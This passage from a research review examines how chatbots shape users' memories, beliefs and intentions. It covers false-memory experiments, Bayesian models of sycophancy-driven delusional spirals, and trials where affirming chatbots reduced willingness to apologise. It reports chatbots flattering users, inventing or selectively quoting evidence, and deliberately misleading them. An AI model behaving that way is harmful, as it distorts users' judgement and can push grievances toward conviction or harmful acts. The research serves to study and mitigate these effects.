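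*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that slipped false information into a discussion. Its 180 participants read an article and then did nothing more, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. People who talked to it also remembered the fewest true points, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The paper's abstract states that the misleading summary increased false memories too, but Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance.

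In Chan and colleagues' study, confidence in the false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group, but in the later experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they recalled. Perhaps Chan and colleagues' participants felt surer because the chatbot had told them they were right, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be certain.

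Both experiments come from the MIT Media Lab, and neither replicates the other. The nearest follow-up, by Zhou and colleagues, instead compared two kinds of assistant. In it, 28 people watched a robbery video and wrote a witness statement with either an ordinary GPT assistant or one that followed a standard eyewitness protocol. People with the ordinary assistant judged the intruder significantly more harshly. In that group, those who thought they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust the assistant, whereas suggestibility theory emphasises the danger to people who are unsure. The sample was small and everyone used GPT, so the study can't show whether having an assistant made memories worse.

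Other researchers have found that chatbots can be good interviewers. Dando and Adam (2025) found in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* that giving a first account to a chatbot helped witnesses remember more in a later interview. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged 6 to 8 answered questions about a filmed event. ChatGPT asked fewer questions than the human interviewers and drew less false information overall, but no less per question. The danger in Chan and colleagues' experiment therefore came from what the researchers had instructed the chatbot to say, and there is no reason to expect it from every chatbot that asks questions.

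### Answers that end with a hint

The man's conversation ended with an offer, as chatbot replies often do. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, studied a related technique with 300 people and analyzed data from 282 of them. Participants used a chatbot to form opinions on proposals such as a carbon tax. One version only answered their questions. Another ended its first answer by hinting that certain people would support the proposal and others would oppose it, without giving their reasons.

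The hints led people to ask an average of 4.27 questions per topic instead of 3.56, and to spend about 680 seconds on each instead of 567. People also mentioned more of the possible perspectives in their written opinions (47.0% compared with 42.1%).

Another version let users click a link to see what a supporter or opponent might think. On average, they clicked these links 3.55 times per topic and typed only 2.04 questions of their own. They asked more questions in total than users of any other version, but their opinions did not cover a significantly wider range of perspectives than those of people who used the plain chatbot. Many people seem to take a next step if a chatbot offers one, whether or not it broadens their thinking.

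Yamamoto's hints contained nothing misleading and always pointed in both directions, whereas an offer to plan Saturday's meeting points in only one. The offer might also prolong the conversation, but there is no reason to expect it to make the man consider more points of view. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to one of its ChatGPT models that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", including sentences that begin "If you want…". The announcement doesn't concern harmful intentions, but fewer such endings would mean fewer occasions for an offer like the one the man received.

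### From memories to intentions

A false memory could lead to a harmful intention indirectly. If the chatbot's questions led the man to falsely remember his brother laughing at him, the man would have a new reason for revenge. But he could believe this and still decide to do nothing. The false-memory experiments show that chatbots can change what people believe about the past, but the experiments didn't measure what people decided to do.

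They also concerned details that mattered little to the participants, such as whether a robber had a tattoo. People might defend their own wishes more firmly than their memory of a stranger's appearance. But someone who doubts a chatbot's account of their feelings has nothing like a video to check it against.

Better evidence comes from studies that give people altered versions of what they have said about themselves. In *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback*, van Helvoort, Otgaar and Merckelbach (2020) asked 80 students how often they had experienced 39 symptoms, such as tension or sleepiness, on a scale from 0 to 5. A mock computer program then showed each student six of their own ratings, two of which the researchers had raised by two points. About two-thirds accepted both inflated ratings. Of these, 71% wrote explanations that fitted the inflated ratings better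 than their original ones.

When they rated their symptoms again, students who had accepted the false ratings scored those symptoms nearly a point higher, on average, than students who had rejected the ratings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*, the researchers tried to remove any pressure to go along by presenting the program as unfinished, encouraging students to question its results and showing appreciation when they did. Compliance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

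This is the closest parallel to the chatbot's first reply, which also repeated the man's statement back to him in a stronger form. It suggests that a stronger paraphrase can change how people judge their own feelings, even though the theory of interrogative suggestibility doesn't cover this effect. Exaggerating a person's statement may also influence them more than understating it, since participants in *Symptom self reports are susceptible to misinformation* adopted inflated ratings more clearly than reduced ones. If the same holds for anger, a chatbot couldn't undo an exaggerated paraphrase just by understating the next one.

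*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) examined intentions rather than symptoms. Shortly before a Swedish election, the researchers asked participants how they intended to vote and what they thought about 12 political issues. They secretly changed enough of 113 participants' answers to favour the opposing coalition, then asked these participants to justify the answers. The participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% of the participants endorsed a summary that put them on the other side.

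The researchers then asked people again how they would vote. On a 100-millimetre scale, the intentions of people whose answers had been altered moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false summary, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true one in a control group. About half of those who didn't move said they were relying on their ideological identity or past votes.

This effect, known as choice blindness, doesn't always extend to intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method in Argentina for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and voting intentions did not change. Their participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even those they had not challenged, as if they had sensed that something was wrong. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many people notice the switch but may not report it, so some apparent acceptance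 is compliance.

Even so, people's intentions can apparently change after they see a distorted version of their own views, without anyone arguing for the change. The experiments recorded the voting intentions people stated minutes later, not how they voted. Deciding to hurt someone also means overcoming fear and moral objections that hardly arise in choosing between two ordinary coalitions. It would therefore be rash to assume that the effect on harmful intentions is of similar size.

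### Other explanations for the effect of agreement

Suggestibility is mainly a theory of how people take in what someone else has introduced, so other explanations may better account for why an agreeing chatbot might strengthen a user's intention.

One alternative is social reinforcement, in which people say more of whatever gets approval. It could work without a leading question, a false premise or any uncertainty. It makes two predictions that suggestibility theory does not. If the chatbot responded warmly whenever the man mentioned revenge and blandly whenever he mentioned his doubts, it predicts that he would talk more about revenge, even if he had been sure of his feelings at the start. It also predicts that he would talk about revenge less once the approval stopped.

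In earlier research cited by Chan and colleagues, interviewers confirmed details that witnesses had made up, and the witnesses became more likely to remember those details falsely and more confident in them. This fits the account closely because the false details came from the witnesses, just as the thought of revenge came from the man. But the research concerned memories, and a witness who hears "that's right" might reasonably think the interviewer has other evidence. The man has no such reason to treat a chatbot's approval as evidence of what he wants.

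A second explanation is commitment and consistency, people's tendency to stand by a position after stating it or giving reasons for it. If this explanation is right, the man should become more determined if he explains in his own words why his brother deserves to suffer than if he reads the same explanation from the chatbot. The effect should also outlast the conversation and be hard to undo.

*Depolarizing American voters* offers one reason why this might happen. Its researchers think that people who receive false feedback about their survey answers treat those answers as evidence of their own views and infer what their reasons must have been. Some evidence suggests that the results are also hard to reverse. In *Exaggerating psychopathology produces residual effects that are resistant to corrective feedback*, Merckelbach, Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues gave people an opportunity to exaggerate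 psychological symptoms and found effects that persisted after correction. The experiment is weak evidence because each group had only 15 people.

But people don't always strive to be consistent. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, secretly altered what witnesses had written about a filmed kidnapping. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, and most contradicted at least one answer that appeared to be their own. When they accepted an altered answer, they changed their later account to match it 68% of the time. Of the corrected answers, 64% were still closer to the false answer than the person's original answer had been. So if the man had objected to the chatbot's paraphrase, he might still have settled on something slightly stronger than "part of me might".

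The third explanation is shared delusion, or *folie à deux*, in which two parties strengthen each other's false belief, as in Dohnány and colleagues' simulated conversations. It predicts that the user and chatbot influence each other, whereas suggestibility theory gives the questioner a more fixed role.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this prediction on more than 390,000 messages in the logs of the 19 users Moore and colleagues had studied. They used a language model to label each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then checked whether each party's earlier messages helped to predict the other's later ones. A statistical model in which users and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was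 weaker at first but lasted longer.

The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot may therefore pick up a theory from the user and keep to it, much as a police officer keeps to a mistaken theory of a crime. If so, the chatbot's paraphrase of the man's first message could affect the rest of the conversation more than the message itself.

The logs came from people who had suffered severe delusional episodes while using chatbots, and Mehta and colleagues could not experimentally change what the chatbots said. Some of the influence their model attributed to the chatbots might have come from something outside the conversations, such as a worsening illness. Shared delusion also requires a false belief, but a harmful intention does not, since the man may be right about what his brother did at dinner.

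Ordinary persuasion is another possible explanation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Such persuasion should depend on the reasons the chatbot gives. The man's chatbot gave him hardly any, so if his intention grew, its arguments probably didn't cause it.

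## How can repeated agreement turn a doubt into a conviction?

Agreement can strengthen a belief even without an argument, because people treat it as evidence. If three people who knew a man all thought he was a liar, it would be reasonable to trust him less. A chatbot's agreement can look like the same kind of evidence, although the chatbot may only be repeating what the user said.

In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum published a mathematical model of a user who keeps making this mistake. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reproduces and extends the model. The user is an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in proportion to new evidence. She has no desire to be proved right or flattered, so if she becomes deluded, those desires can't be the cause.

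### One round of the model

The woman who blamed a former friend for the loss of her job can stand in for this user. Suppose that he did give her employer false information, but by mistake, and that she is unsure whether he lied. She has pasted years of his messages into the chat. Each round then has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that he lied, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she calls it a mistake.
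2. The chatbot looks at two of his messages, each either hostile or friendly. The chance that a message is hostile is 3/5 if he lied and 2/5 if he did not.
3. The chatbot reports on one message. An impartial reply picks one at random and describes it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

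The sycophancy rate is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false view at any point. The 99% threshold represents confidence high enough that someone might act dangerously on a false belief.

The chatbot in this model isn't trying to convince her of anything. When she voices her doubt, a sycophantic reply supports the doubt.

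### Twelve confirmations

The worked odds below, and later figures introduced as calculations, are original calculations from the model's settings, not results that Chandra and colleagues report.

A hostile message is 1.5 times as likely if the friend lied as if he didn't (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each report of a hostile message therefore multiplies the odds that he lied by 1.5, and each report of a friendly message divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 20 hostile reports and 8 friendly ones have the same effect as 12 hostile reports alone.

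| Confirmations minus contradictions | Odds that he lied | Her confidence that he lied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 38 to 1 | 97.5% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

More initial doubt that he lied would make surprisingly little difference. If she had at first thought it only 10% likely, she would need 17 net confirmations instead of 12.

The figure of twelve depends on likelihoods that Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrarily, so it doesn't estimate how many messages it takes to delude a real person. If she thought a liar three times as likely to send a hostile message, five net confirmations would be enough. They report, however, that the general pattern doesn't depend on the likelihoods they chose.

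If a chatbot always agrees with a user who suspects that her friend lied, its agreement is equally likely whether or not the friend did, so it shouldn't change her estimate of the odds. She may calculate those odds correctly and still become too certain, because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot's agreement is evidence. She also helps produce this misleading evidence, since each confirmation makes her more likely to voice the suspicion again, which makes another confirmation more likely.

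### How often the simulated user spirals

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never spiralled. The proportion of conversations that spiralled was significantly higher even at a rate of 0.1, and it rose to half at a rate of 1. At that rate, the replies contain no information about the world, and the user drifts towards whichever view she happened to favour early on. Konigsberg re-ran the model with 50 rounds and found spirals in 44.5% of conversations at a rate of 0.8 and 50.6% at a rate of 1.

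To check whether false information in general could explain some of this, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above 0. By calculation, a chatbot that always replied at random would take the user past 99% confidence in the false view in about 23% of 100-round conversations, less than half as often as one that always agreed. Random errors often cancel out instead of accumulating in the direction the user is already leaning, as sycophantic errors do.

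The realistic rate of sycophancy is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70% for leading models, citing a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the most flattering evidence available. The choice of rate matters greatly because the calculated proportion of spirals is about 31% at a rate of 0.5 but only 6% at 0.15.

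Batista and Griffiths also analysed a milder form of sycophancy, in which the chatbot generates examples of the kind the user would see if her stated hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most flattering evidence. They proved that the average belief across many users does not change, because the chatbot's examples match what the users already expected, but that each user grows more certain of her own hypothesis. A researcher who measured only average opinion could therefore miss that some users had become convinced of one view and others of its opposite. Batista and Griffiths then used a number puzzle to test their prediction about confidence on 557 people.

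### A chatbot that never lies

One obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues simulated a "factual" sycophant, which reports only true evidence but selects what to include.

In the example, the friend made an honest mistake, so each message has a 40% chance of being hostile, and an impartial chatbot will report a hostile one 40% of the time. A factual sycophant can support the woman's suspicion if at least one of the two messages is hostile, and the chance of that is 1 − (3/5 × 3/5), or 64%. If she instead says the mistake was honest, the sycophant can report a friendly message 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the impartial chatbot.

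So a factual sycophant also helps users who lean towards the truth. By calculation, if every reply is sycophantic, the evidence moves a user towards the truth on average when she is less than about 71% confident in the false view, and further from it when she is more confident than that. If she starts at even odds, three more confirmations of the false view than disconfirmations are enough to take her past 71%.

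The next table shows the calculated share of users who would ever reach 99% confidence in the false view in a conversation with no time limit. A limit of 100 rounds would somewhat lower the figures for the factual chatbot. As a check on the method, the 44% in the table is close to the 44.5% that Konigsberg found by simulation.

| Sycophancy rate | Chatbot that may invent evidence | Chatbot limited to true evidence |
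|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The simulations had the same pattern. Spirals were less common with the factual sycophant, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was significant even at a rate of 0.1. Fact-checking a chatbot's statements one by one would miss this problem. Every hostile message the chatbot quoted to the woman could be genuine, and she would still get a false impression of her friend because it left out other messages.

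### A user who has been warned

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but didn't tell her how often. She first treats every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then revises her beliefs about both her friend and the chatbot after each reply.

Agreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot that may invent evidence. The first confirmation then multiplies the odds that the user is right by a calculated 1.14 instead of 1.5. A contradiction keeps its full strength because a sycophantic reply would never contradict the user, so one contradiction cancels about three such agreements.

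The warning greatly reduced the number of spirals. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, but became rarer from 0.6 upwards, apparently because the user noticed that the chatbot agreed with everything. When the chatbot was limited to true evidence, spirals were significantly more common than the baseline from a rate of 0.2. Among warned users, a sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true evidence caused more spirals than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect.

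These results show that a warning doesn't fully prevent spiralling, but the remaining effect is small. Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at any sycophancy rate, though the conversations were shorter and each condition had at most 1,500 trials, so the tests might have missed a slight increase. Probability theory also limits how often spiralling can happen. If a reasoner starts at even odds and her assumptions about the chatbot are right, she can reach 99% confidence in something false in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The naive user easily exceeds this limit because her assumptions are wrong.

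A warning label is unlikely to work as well for real people as it does in the model, where the warned user discounts every reply by exactly the right amount throughout the conversation. In suggestibility tests, people who were warned about misleading questions still gave in to some of them, though less often than people who weren't warned.

Even a perfectly cautious user who has been warned learns only that a very sycophantic chatbot's replies are worthless, so she stays about as unsure as she was at the start. The woman would avoid a false conviction about her friend, but she wouldn't find out that he had made a mistake.

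### Two parties reinforcing each other

The model explains how agreement could mislead someone with no psychological weaknesses. Dohnány and colleagues offer a verbal account that centers on such weaknesses and compare long conversations with a chatbot to *folie à deux*, or shared delusion.

In their account, people bring two biases to the conversation. Confirmation bias leads them to give too much weight to information that fits what they already believe, and motivated reasoning leads them towards comforting conclusions. The people whose ratings train chatbots to agree have the same biases. The chatbot then agrees with the user in fluent, confident language, and seems to be a knowledgeable and sympathetic companion. As her belief grows stronger, she expresses it more strongly, and the chatbot responds to the stronger version.

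The user may also come to believe that the chatbot understands her. As she does, she may become more attached to it and spend less time with other people, who might have disagreed with her. Dohnány and colleagues use the phrase "single-person echo chamber" for a conversation that repeats people's own interpretations back to them, amplified and apparently confirmed by an outside source. They describe much of their proposal as speculative and say that no one knows how common the process is.

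The two accounts fit together fairly well. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs on little evidence, which the model could represent as a larger multiplier. If the woman counted each hostile message as two, she would pass 99% after six net confirmations instead of twelve. But the accounts differ on who is at risk. In Chandra and colleagues' model, any trusting user can spiral, whereas Dohnány and colleagues think the mechanism affects the general population more subtly and expect the greatest harm among people with mental health difficulties.

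In real conversations, a chatbot's earlier messages also influence its later ones, which the model leaves out. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so a single expression of doubt is enough to change what it supports. In the logs of 19 users with severe delusions, Mehta and colleagues found that a user's brief influence on the chatbot halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve, and it could build up as more delusional messages followed. This accumulated influence raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold in about a quarter of the chatbot's messages. If the same holds for grievances, the woman's doubts would influence the chatbot less than they do in the model. But the estimates rely on labels of what the messages expressed, which may differ from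 what the users privately believed.

### Friends and other evidence

The woman in the model gets information only from the chatbot. In real life, she might also talk to a former colleague or run into the friend himself. Suppose she received one honest piece of evidence of the usual strength for every chatbot reply. If she were already nearly certain that he had lied, calculation shows that a factual sycophant would still outweigh that evidence on average. Two honest pieces per reply would be enough to outweigh the sycophant, but she would need six against a chatbot that always agreed and could invent evidence.

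Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, studied outside evidence with a different kind of model, in which belief changes continuously. For a user with no initial leaning, the rate of change is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

where H is the logarithm of the odds on the false view. The first term is the push from sycophancy. Its strength, a, is the degree to which the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. The second term, in which r is a constant, pulls her back towards being undecided. If a is less than 2r, the pull wins and any leaning fades. If a is greater than 2r, even a slight leaning grows until it settles at a firm conviction in one direction or the other.

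In the model, honest evidence steadily pushes belief towards the truth, and if it is strong enough, the false conviction collapses. The evidence needed rises steeply with the strength of the sycophancy, a. When r is 0.5, the model's equation implies that raising a from 1.5 to 2 nearly triples the evidence needed, from about 0.33 to 0.90 in the model's units. If people respond similarly, a fact that would have settled the woman's doubts early on might have no lasting effect a week later.

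Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities from data. They also treat a warned user as having almost no taste for flattery, which reduces a to roughly zero and makes her safe by assumption. Chandra and colleagues' model is more informative about whether a warning protects the user, because its warned user has to work out from the replies how far to trust the chatbot.

A friend can correct the user only if the friend has independent information. Konigsberg added a second person who knew nothing about the matter and talked to the user for ten rounds after the user had finished with the chatbot. On average, this person ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth when the chatbot had been fully sycophantic than when it had been impartial. The effect was nearly as large when the user had been warned as when the user was naive.

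Konigsberg explains that a warned user's bias is harder to notice because she sounds moderate. A simpler explanation is probably that she has learned nothing from a chatbot she distrusts, so she has nothing useful to tell anyone, whereas a user of an impartial chatbot can pass on the truth. The extension also doesn't test whether a friend could change the user's mind, since only the second person's beliefs change in that conversation.

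Nielsen and Osler (2026) raise a deeper objection to all these models in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They argue that researchers who ask only whether chatbots strengthen false beliefs miss a change in how a person experiences reality. People ordinarily feel that they live in a world they share with others. A sycophantic chatbot may preserve that feeling by seeming to be someone else who sees things the same way, even as the person withdraws into an increasingly private world. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift", and it need not involve psychosis or any delusion.

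In the Bayesian model's terms, the change would affect how much weight the woman gives each source. If a former colleague defended her friend, she might no longer see the colleague as a witness, only as someone who doesn't understand. More evidence of the same kind would then do little to change her mind. The proposal is philosophical, and according to the paper, the field so far has only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries.

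### From "he wronged me" to "I will act"

Even if the model is right about beliefs, it doesn't explain intentions. Chandra and colleagues' example of a dangerous act is cancelling a vaccination appointment. Someone who wants to stay healthy and becomes certain that vaccines are dangerous needs little further reason to cancel. But the woman could be certain that her friend lied and respond by complaining to her old employer, cutting off the friend, or doing nothing.

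Suppose she will act only if her confidence that he lied, multiplied by how much she wants revenge on a liar, exceeds the strength of her reasons not to, including the harm she expects to herself, her fear and her moral objections. Raising her confidence from 80% to 99% increases that product by less than a quarter. If she was far from acting at 80%, becoming certain would not be enough. She would also have to want revenge more, or come to see it as less wrong or less harmful to herself.

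A chatbot could influence each of these separately. It might make revenge seem less wrong by telling her that wanting justice is a sign of self-respect, or reduce her fear by praising her courage. Neither reply would be evidence about whether he lied. Whether he deserves to suffer has no true answer, so the model cannot be used to describe an impartial chatbot that would lead her to one. At most, she might treat the chatbot's approval as evidence of what a fair-minded person would think. That question does have an answer, and a sycophantic chatbot could mislead her about it in the same way.

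Some tests of chatbots separate belief from action. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) lists delusion reinforcement and harm enablement separately in its subtitle, and proposes a four-phase path from harmless use to a crisis. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes one simulated user who regards paranoid experiences as a special gift and another who is considering acting on suspicions, for instance by confronting the supposed persecutors. A chatbot might respond well to one of these users and badly to the other.

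The model also would not capture an intention that grew alongside a true belief. If the friend really had lied, the woman might become 99% sure of it and decide to hurt him in the same conversation, and Chandra and colleagues would not count it as a spiral. To detect this, researchers would have to ask her separate questions throughout the conversation about what she believed he had done, what she thought he deserved and what she meant to do.

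## What have experiments with people shown?

To test directly whether a chatbot can amplify a harmful intention, researchers would have to recruit people who were already thinking of hurting themselves or someone else, then randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that encouraged them to do it. Nobody could justify that experiment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that they measured only minor harms mainly because causing real harm to participants would be indefensible.

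Experimenters study outcomes milder than actual harm, such as whether someone is willing to apologise after a quarrel, and some exclude anyone who is unwell. Random assignment lets them conclude that the chatbot's replies caused a change, which a chat log alone can't establish. Whether the same thing would happen to a person in crisis is a judgement that depends on who took part and how closely the outcome resembles a decision to do harm.

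### Who was in the right?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot sides with a person about their own conduct. To measure how often chatbots do this, they first gave 11 language models three sets of messages and, among replies that took a clear position, counted those that endorsed the user's action.

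Overall, the paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's action in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. These actions ranged from forging a signature to self-harm, so the 47% is not an estimate of how often the models endorsed self-harm.

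Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which most people would think them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

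| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people have firmer views of their own disputes than of imaginary ones. Neither the warmth of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to these two outcomes. An interviewer's manner affects how far people give in to leading questions, but here the content of the reply seems to have mattered more. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those the AI had endorsed.

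People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Sycophancy affected people's judgement more if they thought the adviser was objective, and many described a model that had merely echoed them as "fair" or "honest".

Willingness to repair a real quarrel is one of the closest outcomes to a harmful intention that anyone has measured, because it concerns what a person means to do about someone else. The two are still very different, since a man who won't apologise to his brother is leaving old damage unrepaired, not planning to add to it as he would be if he wanted revenge.

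Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across demographic groups and personalities, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their results suggest that a person needn't be vulnerable to be affected. But the traits they list don't include mental illness or current distress, so it remains unclear whether vulnerable people are affected more.

### Approval, or the absence of criticism?

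All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. The two groups might have differed because approval made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made people less sure, or both. Only the first effect would be amplification. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. To produce the neutral replies, the researchers had a second run of the model remove any validating or affirming language. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less able to see that person's point of view.

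Criticism may have caused much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, with approval adding little. Alternatively, people may have heard agreement in the neutral replies too, in which case a chatbot that leaves a grievance unchallenged could do about as much harm as one that praises it. Blaming someone is also not quite the same as feeling in the right, so the two results may not conflict. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring people's views before and after the conversation and adding a group that talked to no chatbot.

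People who talk to a chatbot that approves of them end up surer of themselves and less inclined to make amends than people who talk to one that challenges them. A developer who removed the praise without adding any challenge might therefore reduce these effects less than expected.

### Three weeks of advice

The same paper reports a longer trial, in which 1,364 American adults talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those who talked to a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, neglecting sleep or relying on an unhealthy way of coping.

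People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice than people who used the neutral or challenging one. They were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging chatbot, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. So intention can apparently rise without a matching rise in certainty, which a model of belief alone would not predict. A less worrying explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot tends to recommend what the user already wanted to do, and people readily say they intend to follow such advice.

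The intentions did not grow from week to week. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them increased. This is some evidence against a slow build-up, but the trial was unlikely to produce one because the researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation and participants picked from 16 topics. Someone in a delusional spiral, by contrast, may return to the same subject for weeks with a chatbot that has the earlier messages.

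The trial found modest signs of dependence. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but those who used the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference than those who used the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). Someone with thoughts of harm who felt the same way might not tell a friend who could have objected.

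None of these effects was concentrated among people with weaker social ties, which is mild evidence that isolation doesn't make people more susceptible. But the participants were a cross-section of American adults, and few were likely to be in crisis. People felt no better or worse overall with the sycophantic chatbot than with the others. The paper also cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice does not improve their well-being.

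### Surer opinions and wrong guesses

Other experiments have found that a chatbot's agreement slightly strengthens people's opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) describes three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with a control group, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while a disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

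The third experiment tested the effects of approval and information separately. A sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme than a disagreeable one did, but only when both supplied facts. The one-sided facts apparently changed opinions, while the approval only made the conversation more enjoyable.

This seems to conflict with the findings on quarrels, where a reply could change people's judgement with hardly any new information, but the questions were different. Someone arguing about gun control can look for evidence, while someone who wonders whether they behaved badly mostly has other people's opinions to go on, so an endorsement can itself serve as evidence. A user with a grievance is probably more like the second person, unless the chatbot starts finding facts to support the grievance.

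An ordinary chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity in Rathje and colleagues' experiment. Batista and Griffiths found a clearer effect from ordinary chatbot behaviour in a puzzle where people had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot. If someone guessed that the numbers went up by two, a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the actual rule.

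| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot instructed to confirm users' beliefs. In both groups, more than 90% of final answers were wrong, yet average confidence had risen. Like the factual sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot had told participants nothing false.

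Solving a number puzzle is very different from intending harm. People have little stake in whether the rule is "even numbers", and they may defend a grievance more stubbornly than a guess they made a minute ago. The experiment is useful mainly because it produced false confidence without unusual users or a specially flattering chatbot.

### Chatbots with orders to manipulate

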